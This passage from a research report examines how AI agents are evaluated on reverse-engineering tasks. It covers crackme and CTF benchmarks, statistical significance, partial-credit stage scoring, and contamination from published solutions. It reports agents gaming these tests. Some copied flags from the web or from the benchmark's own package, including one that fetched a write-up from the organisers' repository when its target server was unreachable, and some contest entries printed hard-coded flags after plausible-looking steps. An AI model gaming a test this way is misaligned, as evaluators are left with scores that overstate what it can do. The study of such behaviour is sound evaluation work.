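|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 solved it | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 failed | 0 | 1 |

The eight crackmes on which the models had the same result don't help to rank them. The evidence comes from the four that only GPT-5.5 solved: the misleading branches, the debugger check, the checksum and the Go keygen. If the models were equally good, Claude would have been as likely as GPT-5.5 to be the only solver of each. GPT-5.5 would then be the only solver of all four with probability 1/16, and one model or the other would be with probability 1/8. The second probability is the p-value of the exact paired test, 0.125, which is above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

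With only four disagreements, no result could have reached that threshold. Five disagreements that all favour the same model give a p-value of 0.0625, and six give 0.031. The eight public crackmes add one that only GPT-5.5 solved and none that only Claude solved, so the p-value for all twenty tasks is 0.0625. GPT-5.5 is probably better than Claude at these tasks, but CrackMeBench is too small to confirm it. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing and treats the scores as coming from separate sets of tasks, gives 0.155 for the twelve generated tasks.

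Each model also had only one run per crackme. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, points out that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. A second run might have changed one or two of the four disagreements.

Each additional pair of models compared raises the chance that at least one difference will look significant by luck. GPT-5.5 solved six generated crackmes that Kimi K2 failed, and Kimi K2 solved none that GPT-5.5 failed, which gives a p-value of 0.031. But three models make three pairs, and a simple correction divides the 0.05 threshold by three, to 0.017, so this difference is not significant after the correction. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that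 claims about ranking need both paired comparisons and a correction of this kind.

Benkraouda and colleagues tested nine models and report that GPT-5.4 solved 48.8% of the challenges, while the older GPT-5 solved 54.7%. They look for causes of this decline, but the gap is about five challenges and may be due to chance. Even if GPT-5 solved five challenges that GPT-5.4 missed, and GPT-5.4 solved none that GPT-5 missed, the p-value would be 0.0625 before correcting for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons among the nine models.

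### Many variants of few programs

These calculations all assume that challenges are independent, so that success on one reveals nothing about the next beyond the model's general ability. Variants of one program break this assumption. An agent that has worked out how a program encodes its files can probably do it again when the same source code is compiled with different settings, so the second success is weaker evidence of ability than success on a new program.

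The effective sample size is the number of independent challenges that would carry the same information:

```
effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)
```

Here m is the number of variants per program, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results on variants of the same program. The effective sample size falls from the total number of variants when ρ is 0 to the number of programs when ρ is 1.

SRE-Bench has 262 variants of 19 programs, an average of 13.8 per program. If ρ, the correlation between results on variants of the same program, were 0.5, the divisor would be 1 + 12.8 × 0.5 = 7.4, and the 262 variants would be equivalent to about 35 independent challenges (262 / 7.4). A solve rate of 50% would then have a 95% interval of 34% to 66%, compared with 44% to 56% if the variants were independent.

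The true value of ρ could be well above or below 0.5. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a ρ of about 0.74 among school maths problems generated from the same template, but only 0.037 among software repair tasks from the same code repository. SRE-Bench's 262 variants would be equivalent to about 25 independent ones at the first value and about 178 at the second. Builds of one program are more like variants of a template than tasks from one repository. But for most SRE-Bench programs, half of the builds have added protection against analysis, which could make them much harder than the plain ones and so lower the correlation.

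Ignoring the problem can make confidence intervals far too narrow. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from ten templates instead of a hundred, the scores varied about 3.5 times as much from draw to draw. The ordinary intervals did not widen, so the 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Miller found a similar effect in a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Correcting for shared passages tripled the standard error. Evaluators can estimate the correction from the results themselves when there are hundreds of passages, but the estimate is unreliable with only a few programs, and Qiu recommends taking ρ from earlier evaluations.

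This limits what CrackMeBench can gain from its generator, since every new seed reuses the same twelve templates. A hundred seeds per template would give 1,200 crackmes, but if ρ were 0.74, they would provide about as much information as 16 independent ones, so greater precision requires new templates.

### Attempts, budgets and harnesses

A solve rate also depends on how many tries the model gets. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Evaluators run r attempts at a challenge, count the c successes and compute:

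```
pass@k = 1 − C(r − c, k) / C(r, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random all failed. One success in four attempts gives a pass@1 of 25%, a pass@2 of 50% and a pass@4 of 100%.

Published scores mix these measures. GPT-4's score of 5 out of 51 on NYU CTF Bench is a pass@5 result, while its 7 out of 27 on InterCode-CTF comes from single attempts. David and Gervais use "pass@3" differently, to mean three submissions within one run.

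Extra attempts tend to help less than a model's single-attempt score would suggest, because the model fails some challenges almost every time. In Turtayev and colleagues' tests with the original InterCode harness, GPT-4o solved 31% of the tasks in one attempt and 51% in ten. With a 31% chance on every task at every attempt, it would have solved over 97% in ten.

Pass@k suits a crackme because the program shows whether an answer is correct. An analyst who gets four conflicting reports from an agent on a piece of malware still has to work out which one is correct. Spence and colleagues make this point about GPT-6 Astra, whose score on SRE-Bench rises from 88.0% at pass@1 to 99.2% at pass@4 only because a private grader picks out the successes. Pass@1 is the more relevant figure for malware analysis.

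Averaging repeated attempts at each challenge makes a score more precise, up to a point. Miller works through a case in which a model's chance of solving each challenge is spread evenly between zero and one. Compared with one attempt per challenge, two attempts cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. In that case, rerunning 12 crackmes endlessly would give the same precision as running 36 once each.

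The effect of a larger budget varies. Benkraouda and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 more budget on 28 challenges where it had run out, and it solved 14% of them, or about four. GPT-5 solved 10% of 29. Some of these successes may have come from having a second attempt rather than a larger budget. In their tests, 85% of successful runs finished within five minutes, which suggests that CrackMeBench's time limit isn't unreasonably short for puzzles, although their harness and models were different. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help either. Opus 4.7's score fell from 51.7% at the low setting to 44.8% at the highest, a difference of about four challenges at most. But on SRE-Bench's far larger programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 5.8% at medium effort to 55.8% at maximum.

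Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. On the NYU challenges, GPT-5.4 solved 27.1% with a prompt to keep a ledger of facts and hypotheses, and 45.8% with a prompt to alternate between reasoning and acting. An evaluator who tries four prompts and reports the best result has in effect given the model extra attempts. The same harness also does not suit every model. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents web search or a more interactive terminal on Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better and GPT-4o did worse. Using the same harness for every model makes a comparison fair in one sense, but the ranking may not hold under another harness.

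### More challenges of the wrong kind

A second kind of error comes from sampling the wrong population, and adding more challenges of the same kind does not reduce it. If David and Gervais wrote 10,000 independent templates in the style of their first twelve and GPT-5.5 still solved 92%, the interval would shrink to about half a percentage point either side. But that interval would apply only to short Linux programs that check a password, serial number or file. GPT-5.5's success rate on production malware would still be unknown.

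CrackMeBench gives some idea of how large this error can be. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 generated crackmes but only 3 of the 8 public ones (p = 0.018, Fisher's exact test). The evidence that GPT-5.5 does worse on public crackmes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats Claude. Malware differs from the generated crackmes even more than the public ones do.

Survey researchers can often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but only if every group had some chance of selection. In one of Qiu's designs, all 40 software tasks had to come from a single repository, and only three of the twelve repositories had enough. Qiu notes that no weighting could make estimates for the full set from such a sample unbiased, because tasks from the other nine repositories could never be selected. A set made up entirely of puzzles has the same problem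 when used as a sample of malware analysis. Correcting it requires results from malware itself, or evidence that models that do better on the puzzles also do better on malware analysis.

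## What does a captured flag show about understanding?

Tests on malware would solve the sampling problem, but an evaluator would still have to decide what counts as success. On a reversing challenge, success almost always means finding the correct flag, a measure that Benkraouda and colleagues call necessary but insufficient. An agent that works out a program's algorithm but stalls one step before the answer scores zero, just like an agent that never manages to read the file. If the flag is in the file as plain text, an agent can also get full credit without reconstructing the algorithm.

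### What flag scoring gets right

A flag is easy to mark, and because it is either right or wrong, any two evaluators will mark it the same way. Language models can write a confident, orderly account of a program they have misread, but such an account earns no credit without the correct flag. David and Gervais use these accounts only to study how agents fail.

A crackme with a decoy illustrates the advantage. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 24 crackmes from 2025 contests, with up to three attempts at each. The versions of Claude Code, Codex CLI and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro current in December 2025 solved 15, 14 and 19 respectively. One crackme contains a function that looks like the password check but never runs. The decompiler's output suggested that it did run, and several agents derived a solution from it. A fully accurate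 report on that function could still have misled its reader, but as an answer to the crackme, the agents' solution was wrong. Claude Code solved this crackme only after the researchers took the decompiler away.

Lucky guesses are rare too. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of 1,056 flags that agents had recovered in all kinds of CTF challenges, and attributed only one to guessing.

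### Flags without analysis

An agent can still get a genuine flag without understanding much of the program. In the easiest case, it can find the flag by searching. CrackMeBench's first generated crackme stores its password as plain text, so the `strings` utility will list it. If a program decrypts the password before comparing it with the input, the decrypted password is briefly in memory, and a solver can pause the program at the comparison and copy it without looking at the decryption.

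A solver can also bypass the password check by patching the branch that chooses between "Correct" and "Wrong", so that the program carries on as if the password were right. If the program then prints a flag, the solver has the flag without knowing the password. CrackMeBench lets agents patch copies of a crackme, but a patch alone doesn't count as a solution because the answer has to work on the original.

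Solver tools can take over much of the reasoning. The program-analysis library angr performs symbolic execution, which means it treats the input as an unknown, follows the program's branches and collects the conditions each path places on it. The solver Z3 can then look for an input that satisfies the conditions on the path to "Correct". On the three-letter toy crackme, this would probably produce "ctf" without anyone noticing that the program uses XOR.

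Whether such shortcuts are cheating is debatable. Malware analysts take them too, for example when they let a packed file unpack itself. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) explains that contests tolerated solver tools because the player still had to identify the vulnerability, pick the tool and chain the steps. An agent that does all this has shown some skill. But solving a challenge with a shortcut doesn't show that the agent could have solved it without one. An agent that finds a plain-text password, for example, might not be able to recover an encrypted one.

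To find out how often agents take such routes, Milner and colleagues ran six models on 240 challenges from four sets, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF, with a limit of $3 per attempt. Two language models labelled each step in the logs, and human reviewers settled cases where a flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning. Agents executed an attack before recovering 72.9% of the flags. For another 10.9%, the agent derived the flag in its reasoning and the reviewers accepted the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Most of these, 151 flags, were exposed somewhere the agent could read them, while 17 came from memory or an outside source. The unsupported share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench.

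These figures don't transfer directly to reversing, because they cover every CTF category and an "executed attack" is a more natural requirement for breaking into a server than for reading a program. In one reversing challenge, all six models recovered the flag without the intended attack, but the reviewers verified that each had derived it. Reversing challenges are meant to be solved by reading the code and calculating the answer, so the stricter figure of 72.9% would undercount honest solutions in this category.

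An evaluator also can't spot shortcuts by looking for suspicious commands. Running `strings` may be a sensible first step or the entire solution, depending on what it returns. Milner and colleagues tried a simple detector that classified the command which first revealed the flag. It raised an alarm for 28.2% of the flags backed by an executed attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was useless for telling them apart. A person or a model has to read the whole log in order.

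### Why a keygen demands more than a password

Suppose a program adds up the character codes of a user name and XORs the total with 0x5A to get the serial number. For the name "ann", the codes are 97, 110 and 110, which total 317, so the serial is 359. A solver who enters "ann" with any serial and pauses the program at the comparison will see 359 in memory, and the program will accept that number for "ann". For "bob", the total is 307 and the serial is 361, so 359 fails.

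A keygen has to reproduce the addition and the XOR, or something equivalent, to pass a test on hidden user names. Success shows that the agent's account of the calculation predicts what the program will do with new inputs. This is a fairly strong test of understanding, but only of that calculation. An agent could still copy the arithmetic line by line from a decompiler without being able to say what it is for.

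Testing with hidden inputs also reveals a kind of false solution that is easy to miss by eye. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes contest entries for a cryptography challenge that went through plausible intermediate steps, then printed a hard-coded flag in the last line. The flag had the right format but did not come from the calculation.

### Where failed runs stop

Scoring by flag or keygen gives no credit for an unfinished solution. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) calls pass-or-fail scoring "often too coarse" and instead awards partial credit for milestones taken from each challenge's write-up. Many of the agents tested made early progress but failed at later stages.

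Reveree, which Benkraouda and colleagues published in September 2026, does something similar for reversing alone, using the same eight stages for every challenge. Of its 88 challenges, 27 come from picoCTF and 61 from New York University's contests. All nine models used one harness, D-CIPHER, in which a planning agent directs other agents that run commands. Each model had one attempt per challenge, normally with a limit of $3 and 30 rounds of planning.

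Fixed rules check the stages that leave a mechanical trace. For example, triage counts once the agent has run a suitable tool, and the solver stage counts once it has produced a working script, patch or other artefact. A language model judges the four comprehension stages using the agent's reasoning, its commands and their output, and a short sketch of the intended solution. The software removes the flag and any sign of whether the run succeeded, so the judge can't infer understanding from success. The judge must also quote the log for every stage it credits.

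One of the researchers, who has eight years of reverse engineering experience, labelled 15 runs by hand to test this procedure. The rules matched all 60 of the expert's verdicts on the mechanical stages, and the judge matched 53 of 60 on comprehension (88%, with a 95% interval of 78% to 94%). The judge and the expert agreed least often, in 12 of 15 runs, on whether the agent had stated the conditions a valid input must meet. In six of their seven disagreements, the judge withheld credit that the expert gave.

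Ranking the models by stages reached gives a very different order from ranking them by flags:

| Model | Solve rate | Average share of stages reached | Cost per solved challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.4% | 56.3% | $2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.1% | 61.3% | $2.63 |
| GPT-5 nano | 56.5% | 60.0% | $2.39 |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 58.7% | $2.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.9% | 59.1% | $2.52 |
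| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.8% | 53.5% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5 mini | 51.8% | 56.8% | $2.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 56.2% | $2.87 |
| Codex | 44.7% | 62.1% | $0.86 |

Codex (the coding model, not the command-line agent) has the lowest solve rate but the highest stage coverage. It leads Sonnet in coverage by less than one percentage point, which is probably noise, but it is clearly not the weakest model by this measure. Benkraouda and colleagues read a sample of its runs and found that it used the tools and wrote scripts well, then stalled before turning the results into a flag.

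Codex's solve rate is low partly because it stops early. It gave up in 98% of its failed runs, while Sonnet ran out of budget in 95% of its failures. When the researchers told Codex to persist, it solved 15% of the 47 challenges it had failed, or about seven. Added to its earlier successes, those would raise its solve rate to about 53%, the middle of the table. This isn't a fair ranking, because the other models didn't all get a second try, but it suggests that a low solve rate can reflect stopping early as well as a lack of skill.

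### The comprehension stages

The next table gives the percentage of runs that reached each stage, split by whether the run ended with the flag:

| Stage | NYU, solved | NYU, unsolved | picoCTF, solved | picoCTF, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Mapping the program's structure | 64 | 82 | 6 | 36 |
| Following the control flow | 54 | 54 | 67 | 82 |
| Recognising the transformation | 76 | 46 | 77 | 95 |
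| Naming the algorithm | 44 | 21 | 41 | 69 |
| Stating the conditions on the input | 49 | 19 | 59 | 80 |
| Building a solver | 81 | 54 | 71 | 92 |
| Flag | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

On the harder NYU challenges, failed runs get through the early stages about as often as successful ones. A gap appears when the agent has to recognise what the code does to the input, and persists when it has to state the conditions for a valid answer. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that comprehension is the bottleneck.

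On picoCTF, by contrast, agents that failed reached more of the intermediate stages than agents that succeeded, and only 6% of the successful runs mapped the program with a disassembler or decompiler. The researchers call these "shortcut solves". They also describe picoCTF's challenges as mostly easy and based on source code, which would explain why the agents had so little to disassemble. If so, many of these tasks aren't reverse engineering in the usual sense, even though the organisers classify them that way.

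Even on the NYU challenges, the judge found no statement of the conditions that it could credit in about half of the successful runs. Some of those agents may have used a solver tool or read a value from memory. Others may have understood the check and gone straight to writing the script. The judge credits only what it can quote, and it tended to be too strict in the validation sample, where one solved run accounted for four of its seven disagreements with the expert. The share of solutions without understanding is therefore probably lower than the table indicates.

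Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge turned only 14% of Claude Opus 4.7's targeted failures and 10% of GPT-5's into successes. More planning rounds helped GPT-5 in one case out of nine. Changing the prompt also made little difference. Of the cases solved with at least one of four prompting strategies, 72% could be solved with all four. The researchers take these results as a sign that the agents lacked competence more than resources.

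That is plausible for increases of this size, but adding two dollars tests only a little of what a larger budget could do. Raising the reasoning setting to its highest level took Codex from 24.1% to 34.5% on a subset of the NYU challenges, and GPT-5 from 36.4% to 43.6%, although Opus 4.7 got worse. All of these results come from a single harness with capped budgets, and only one annotator, who is also an author, validated the judge. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the nine in the study, so exactly where today's agents stall is an open question. The study's method for finding out will probably stay useful longer than its scores.

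On the NYU challenges, successful agents also tended to move from reading code to writing a solver, while failing agents repeated earlier commands and analysed the whole program again. The scripting may be a result of understanding rather than its cause, because an agent that understands the check knows what to put in a script, so this pattern is not a reason to write scripts sooner.

### Four marks for one program

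*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds partial marks into the task. Each program encrypts whatever the user types and compares the result with a stored target. The benchmark combines 48 standard ciphers, written by hand, with three ways of providing the secret key (stored whole, stored in pieces or generated from a fixed starting number) and three levels of difficulty, which makes 432 challenges. The hardest level hides the constants by which people and tools recognise a cipher. A signature-scanning tool identified 20 of the 48 ciphers at the easiest level and one at the hardest.

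The agent earns up to 25 points for each of four tasks: naming the cipher, extracting the key, writing Python code that reproduces the program's encryption, and finding the flag, which is the input the program accepts. The scoring program runs the agent's code on five hidden inputs, much as one would test a keygen. Agents had the program and its decompiled code to work from, with a limit of 30 rounds and 600,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The best of three attempts counted.

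GPT-5.4 scored highest of the eight models in these tests, published in April 2026, with 64.03 points out of 100. It recovered the flag in 59% of the 432 challenges but earned full marks in only 177 (41.0%). So in roughly 78 challenges it found the flag but lost points on the cipher, the key or the code.

Some of those lost points reflect strict marking. Chen and colleagues found agents that had the right key but submitted its bytes in the wrong order, and others that submitted an intermediate value that was sufficient for decryption. But some agents reproduced the core of the cipher and not the rest of what the program did. That was enough to get the flag, which requires only one correct decryption, but it failed as a general description of the program. Across all models, success on the code and success on the flag had a correlation of 0.8. A flag is therefore good evidence, but not proof,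 that the agent could reconstruct the encryption.

The logs contain some convincing examples of understanding. GPT-5.4 recognised the Serpent cipher from the structure of one program's code, even though the cipher's constants were hidden. It wrote its own version in Python, checked that its output matched the original program's on a sample input, and decrypted the target.

By contrast, agents that couldn't identify a cipher tended to settle on a famous one. GPT-5.2 wrongly answered AES, the most widely known modern cipher, 181 times, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so 306 times. In one run, Doubao-Seed-1.8 got no match from the signature scanner, decided on AES because of a rough resemblance, never reconsidered and finished with zero points. Nishizaka and colleagues saw the same two weaknesses in their crackme runs, where agents mistook early impressions for facts and stuck with a plan after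 it had stopped working.

Reading memory or running a solver tool didn't make these challenges trivial. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who pauses the program at the right moment can copy the finished key, however the program stores it, but the agent still has to find that moment and where the key is. Attempts that used the debugger eight or more times averaged 12.5 points, compared with 32.6 for attempts that never used it. The researchers think heavy debugging is a sign that the agent is already stuck. Two automatic symbolic execution tools, including angr, finished none of the cases within an hour.

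A team of three human experts scored 92.19, about 28 points above GPT-5.4. The experts worked on only 48 programs, all from the hardest level, while the model's average includes easier ones, so the gap would probably be wider on the same programs. But the experts had two hours per program and could search the web. The agent's software may also have lowered the model's score. On 48 of the hardest challenges, with one attempt each, GPT-5.4 recovered 27.1% of the flags in the researchers' own harness and 39.6% in OpenAI's Codex agent, a difference of six flags, some of which may be due to luck.

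### When no program confirms the answer

In a crackme, a missed step usually means no flag, so the agent knows it has to keep looking. Malware analysis has no such signal. If an agent decodes only four of the five server addresses hidden in a backdoor, its report still looks complete, and nobody may notice the omission until the intruders use the fifth address.

False claims also do more harm in real work than in a challenge. Chen and colleagues let agents resubmit without limit and grade only the last valid answer, so an agent that submits AES, then DES, then Serpent loses no marks for the first two. An analyst who names the wrong cipher may lead colleagues to write a decryption tool that can't work, and one who lists a harmless server as malicious may cut off a legitimate service. Flag scores are weak evidence of how often an agent would make such false claims, including false alarms on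 clean files.

Scoring by flags can also make an agent look less useful than it is, because analysts can use partial findings. An agent that identifies the packer, finds the decryption routine and then gives up has saved an analyst time, even though it would score zero on a crackme. Codex ranked last of the nine models by flags but first by stages reached, and an analyst who planned to finish the work themselves might reasonably prefer it, especially at its price.

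Defenders of flag scoring can reply that grading written reports is worse. An agent can easily write a fluent report without any understanding, so someone has to check it. Experts are expensive, and the judge in Reveree disagreed with its expert on three of fifteen verdicts about input conditions, even though the judge was blinded and had to quote its evidence. By contrast, about 84% of the flags that Milner and colleagues traced were supported by either an executed attack or a verified derivation. It therefore makes sense to trust a flag from one agent more than an unchecked report from another.

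This is a good argument against replacing flags with essays. But a flag still isn't sufficient evidence that an agent can analyse malware, and evaluators can automatically check more than the flag. For example, an agent could write a script that extracts server addresses from one sample of a malware family, and the evaluator could run it on other samples that the agent has never seen, much as a keygen can be tested on hidden user names. An expert would still have to establish the correct addresses beforehand and judge whether the rest of the report left anything out.

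## How much of the score comes from published solutions?

An agent can also submit the right flag because the solution is already public. Players publish write-ups after a contest, and some organisers release official solutions. Contamination means that a test task or its solution is in a model's training data. If contamination explains much of a reversing score, the score is a poor guide to how the model would handle a malicious file that nobody has written about.

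### How a solution reaches a model

The most obvious way for published solutions to reach a model is through its training data. Many of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench have had public write-ups for years. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) points out that GPT-4.1's training data runs to June 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to April 2024, so both models may have been trained on solutions to the test. Outsiders can't check this without access to the training data.

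A model can also learn from puzzles that resemble the test. It may never have seen a particular crackme but have read fifty write-ups of others that hide a password in the same way. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* argues that models are reliable on standard exploitation challenges because these are the most common and therefore have the most write-ups. Researchers sometimes train models on puzzles deliberately. Milner and colleagues report that the CTF-Dojo team trained agents on 486 successful runs, which raised their scores by up to 11.6 percentage points.

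If the agent has web access, it can simply look up the solution during the test.

It matters what the model learns from this material. On the toy crackme from earlier, a model might recall the flag and type "ctf" without opening the file. It might recall the method, which is to XOR each character with 0x5A, and do the arithmetic. Or it might never have seen the crackme but recognise XOR from having read about it many times. The last is legitimate skill, and human experts acquire it in much the same way. It would also help with BRICKSTORM, the backdoor that hides its strings with XOR, while remembering one crackme's flag or key would not. The line between a remembered method and a general skill is blurry, though, because a model that has memorised enough methods can handle many new programs.

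### What agents do with a search engine

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of web access by adding a search tool to D-CIPHER, the harness Reveree also uses. They ran it with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 180 NYU challenges from all categories, with three attempts per challenge and about $3 per attempt. The solve rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%.

The logs contained 71 cases of what Lee and colleagues call cheating. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from a website or repository, and in eight it followed a write-up. On a reversing challenge called Insayne, the agent installed the benchmark's Python package, which contains every flag, and printed the one it needed. The rise in the solve rate equals about 62 extra solved challenges across the three models, so copying could account for nearly all of it.

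The instructions probably encouraged this, because they told the agent to begin every plan with a web search. Searching can be legitimate, and human players do it too. On an exploitation challenge called target_practice, the same agent looked up common techniques on a teaching site, found a function in the program that prints the flag, and made the program jump to it. The version without web search solved that challenge the same way. An evaluator who allows web access therefore has to read the logs to tell whether the agent researched techniques or copied a solution.

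David and Gervais cut off network access for CrackMeBench, which prevents agents from looking up published solutions. Agents with access may turn to these solutions when the challenge setup fails. Milner and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the server it was supposed to attack, so it went to the contest organisers' public repository and found a write-up containing the flag. In another run, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it needed, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag from memory.

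Milner and colleagues traced only 17 flags, or 1.6% of the total, to memory or an outside source. The agent recalled nine of them and looked up eight. This count includes only visible cases. If an agent remembers a method and then carries it out, the log looks like an honest solution.

### Asking for the flag without the program

Benkraouda and colleagues tested recall more directly by giving each model a challenge's description and asking for the flag, without providing the program, other files or tools. A model that answers correctly this way has almost certainly memorised the flag. They counted both exact matches and partial matches, in which the answer shares at least four consecutive characters with the real flag.

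On the 27 picoCTF challenges, Claude Opus 4.7 gave two complete flags (7.4%) and seven partial matches (25.9%). GPT-5 gave seven partial matches and Codex gave five, but neither gave a complete flag. On the 61 NYU challenges, no model gave a complete flag or more than two partial matches (3.3%).

The exact matches are good evidence of memorisation. The partial matches are harder to interpret because they require only four characters. Every picoCTF flag starts with the same eight characters, "picoCTF{", so if the prefix counted, any answer in the right format would be a partial match. Benkraouda and colleagues don't say whether they removed the prefix. The partial-match rates are far below 100%, which suggests either that they removed it or that the models usually gave no flag. In the second case, the partial score would mostly reflect how often each model guessed.

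Flags also tend to contain words related to the challenge, with digits in place of some letters. The description of target_practice includes an instruction to aim carefully, and its flag contains "4im3r". A model that guessed this spelling of "aimer" would get a partial match without remembering the flag. The low rate on the NYU challenges suggests that lucky guesses are uncommon there, but picoCTF's flags may be easier to guess. Asking the same question about challenges written after the models' training would show how many partial matches come from guessing.

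Even if we take the exact matches at face value, they explain little of Opus 4.7's score. It solved 25 of the 27 picoCTF challenges when it had the files, and leaving out the two whose flags it knew would still give at least 23 of 25 (92%). The test could miss some memories, however, because a model may recognise a challenge only after seeing the program's text or function names. Finding no exact matches in only 61 NYU challenges is also compatible with a true recall rate of up to about 6%.

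### Changing the name and the description

Benkraouda and colleagues then checked whether agents rely on recognising a challenge by its name or description. For each of three models, they took challenges the model had already solved. They renamed each challenge or paraphrased its description by hand, left everything else unchanged, and reran the agent. The table gives the percentage of these challenges that each model solved again.

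| Model | picoCTF, renamed | picoCTF, paraphrased | NYU, renamed | NYU, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96 | 100 | 92 | 92 |
| Codex | 95 | 95 | 81 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 95 | 95 | 70 | 75 |

Most solutions survived. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents use surface cues and have memorised some material, but also do genuine analysis.

Some of the losses are probably due to chance. The test includes only challenges that the model solved in a single attempt, and a model that solves a hard challenge once may fail it the next time even if it is unchanged. The researchers don't report rerunning the original versions, which they would also need to do to isolate the effect of the new names. The samples are also small. GPT-5's drop of 30 points would match six failures out of 20, and Codex's drop of 18.8 points would match three out of 16.

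The models lost more on the NYU challenges, where they recalled almost no flags, than on picoCTF, where they recalled some. We would expect the opposite if remembered flags caused the losses. Luck would also explain this difference, because the NYU challenges are harder and more of the original solutions probably depended on it. The original names and descriptions may also have contained useful hints or helped the models remember a method.

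This experiment can't detect recall of a method, because the program stayed the same. A model that recognises a program from its text strings, constants or structure can apply the solution it remembers, even if the challenge has been renamed. Giving the program a new password would expose a memorised flag, but exposing a memorised method would require changing the algorithm while keeping the difficulty about the same, which is much harder than renaming a file.

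Lee and colleagues instead told the agent not to use "any pre-trained knowledge" about the assignment and to rely on its own reasoning. GPT-4.1's solve rate on the 180 NYU challenges fell from 14.4% to 9.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 12.8% to 10.0%. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the drop to contamination. This is weak evidence, because an instruction can't remove what a model learned in training, and it may have reduced the model's use of legitimate knowledge of ciphers and tools. The combined drop, from 49 solutions to 35, could also be chance (p is about 0.1 in a simple test that ignores that both conditions used the same challenges).

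### Contests with no write-ups yet

New challenges avoid most of these difficulties because there is normally no write-up to remember or look up during a live contest. A model can still benefit from having read about similar puzzles, so its live results may partly reflect familiarity with the genre.

In July and August 2025, Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live contests. They ran the same three models in two harnesses, D-CIPHER and EnIGMA, again with three attempts and about $3 per attempt. The agents shared one team account, but a program hid each agent's solves from the others. On average, the agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of the older NYU challenges. The best combination, GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA, solved 9.7% of the live challenges and 19.4% of the older ones. At SekaiCTF, one of the harder contests, it was the only one of the six combinations to earn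 a place on the scoreboard.

Contamination could explain part of this gap, but so could a difference in difficulty. CTFtime, a website that tracks contests, assigns each event a weight based on past participation, results and votes. The live contests averaged 39.6, compared with 31.6 for the NYU events. Lee and colleagues consider the two sets broadly comparable, but acknowledge that the weight is a crude measure of difficulty and that they can't separate the effects of difficulty and contamination. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so even an inflated benchmark may rank models correctly.

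Other contests show how much results depend on the event and the agent:

| Contest | Who played | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans, 2025 | Four of seven AI agents | 19 of 20 challenges |
| Cyber Apocalypse, 2025 | CAI, an AI agent | 20 of 62 challenges |
| Cyber Apocalypse, 2025 | Palisade Research's agent, built on Claude Code | 5 of 62 challenges |
| Dragos OT CTF, 2025 | CAI | 32 of 34 challenges |
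| Insomni'hack, 2025–26 season | The top human team, using AI | 27 of 30 challenges |

The AI vs Humans contest is the most relevant to reverse engineering. *CAI* (2025), a paper by the CAI agent's developers, describes the contest's two main categories as cryptography and reversing. An agent that solved 19 of the 20 challenges can have missed at most one reversing challenge. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that the best AI team finished in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams. So agents could already solve some reversing challenges under contest conditions in 2025. But success at one event doesn't guarantee success at another, since CAI solved less than a third of the challenges at Cyber Apocalypse.

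*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) makes a broader claim, that puzzle-based contests are "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents". CAI's developers wrote the paper and have an interest in that conclusion, and some of their own results are less impressive. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI was in 22nd place after three hours and finished 859th. At the Dragos contest, it led after seven to eight hours and finished sixth. These rankings don't separate reversing from the other categories.

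By the 2026 season, there was more evidence that models performed well on new challenges. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, published in July 2026, reports that models solved every binary-exploitation challenge in that year's DiceCTF qualifiers except a difficult one involving the Linux kernel. At Insomni'hack, the top team failed to solve three challenges: one with about eight gigabytes of data that the tools couldn't take in, one with a video game on a physical console, and one that required persuading the organisers in person. These observations come from contests in which people and models worked together, and the paper gives no separate result for reversing. Still, published solutions can't easily explain success on challenges that nobody had yet written up.

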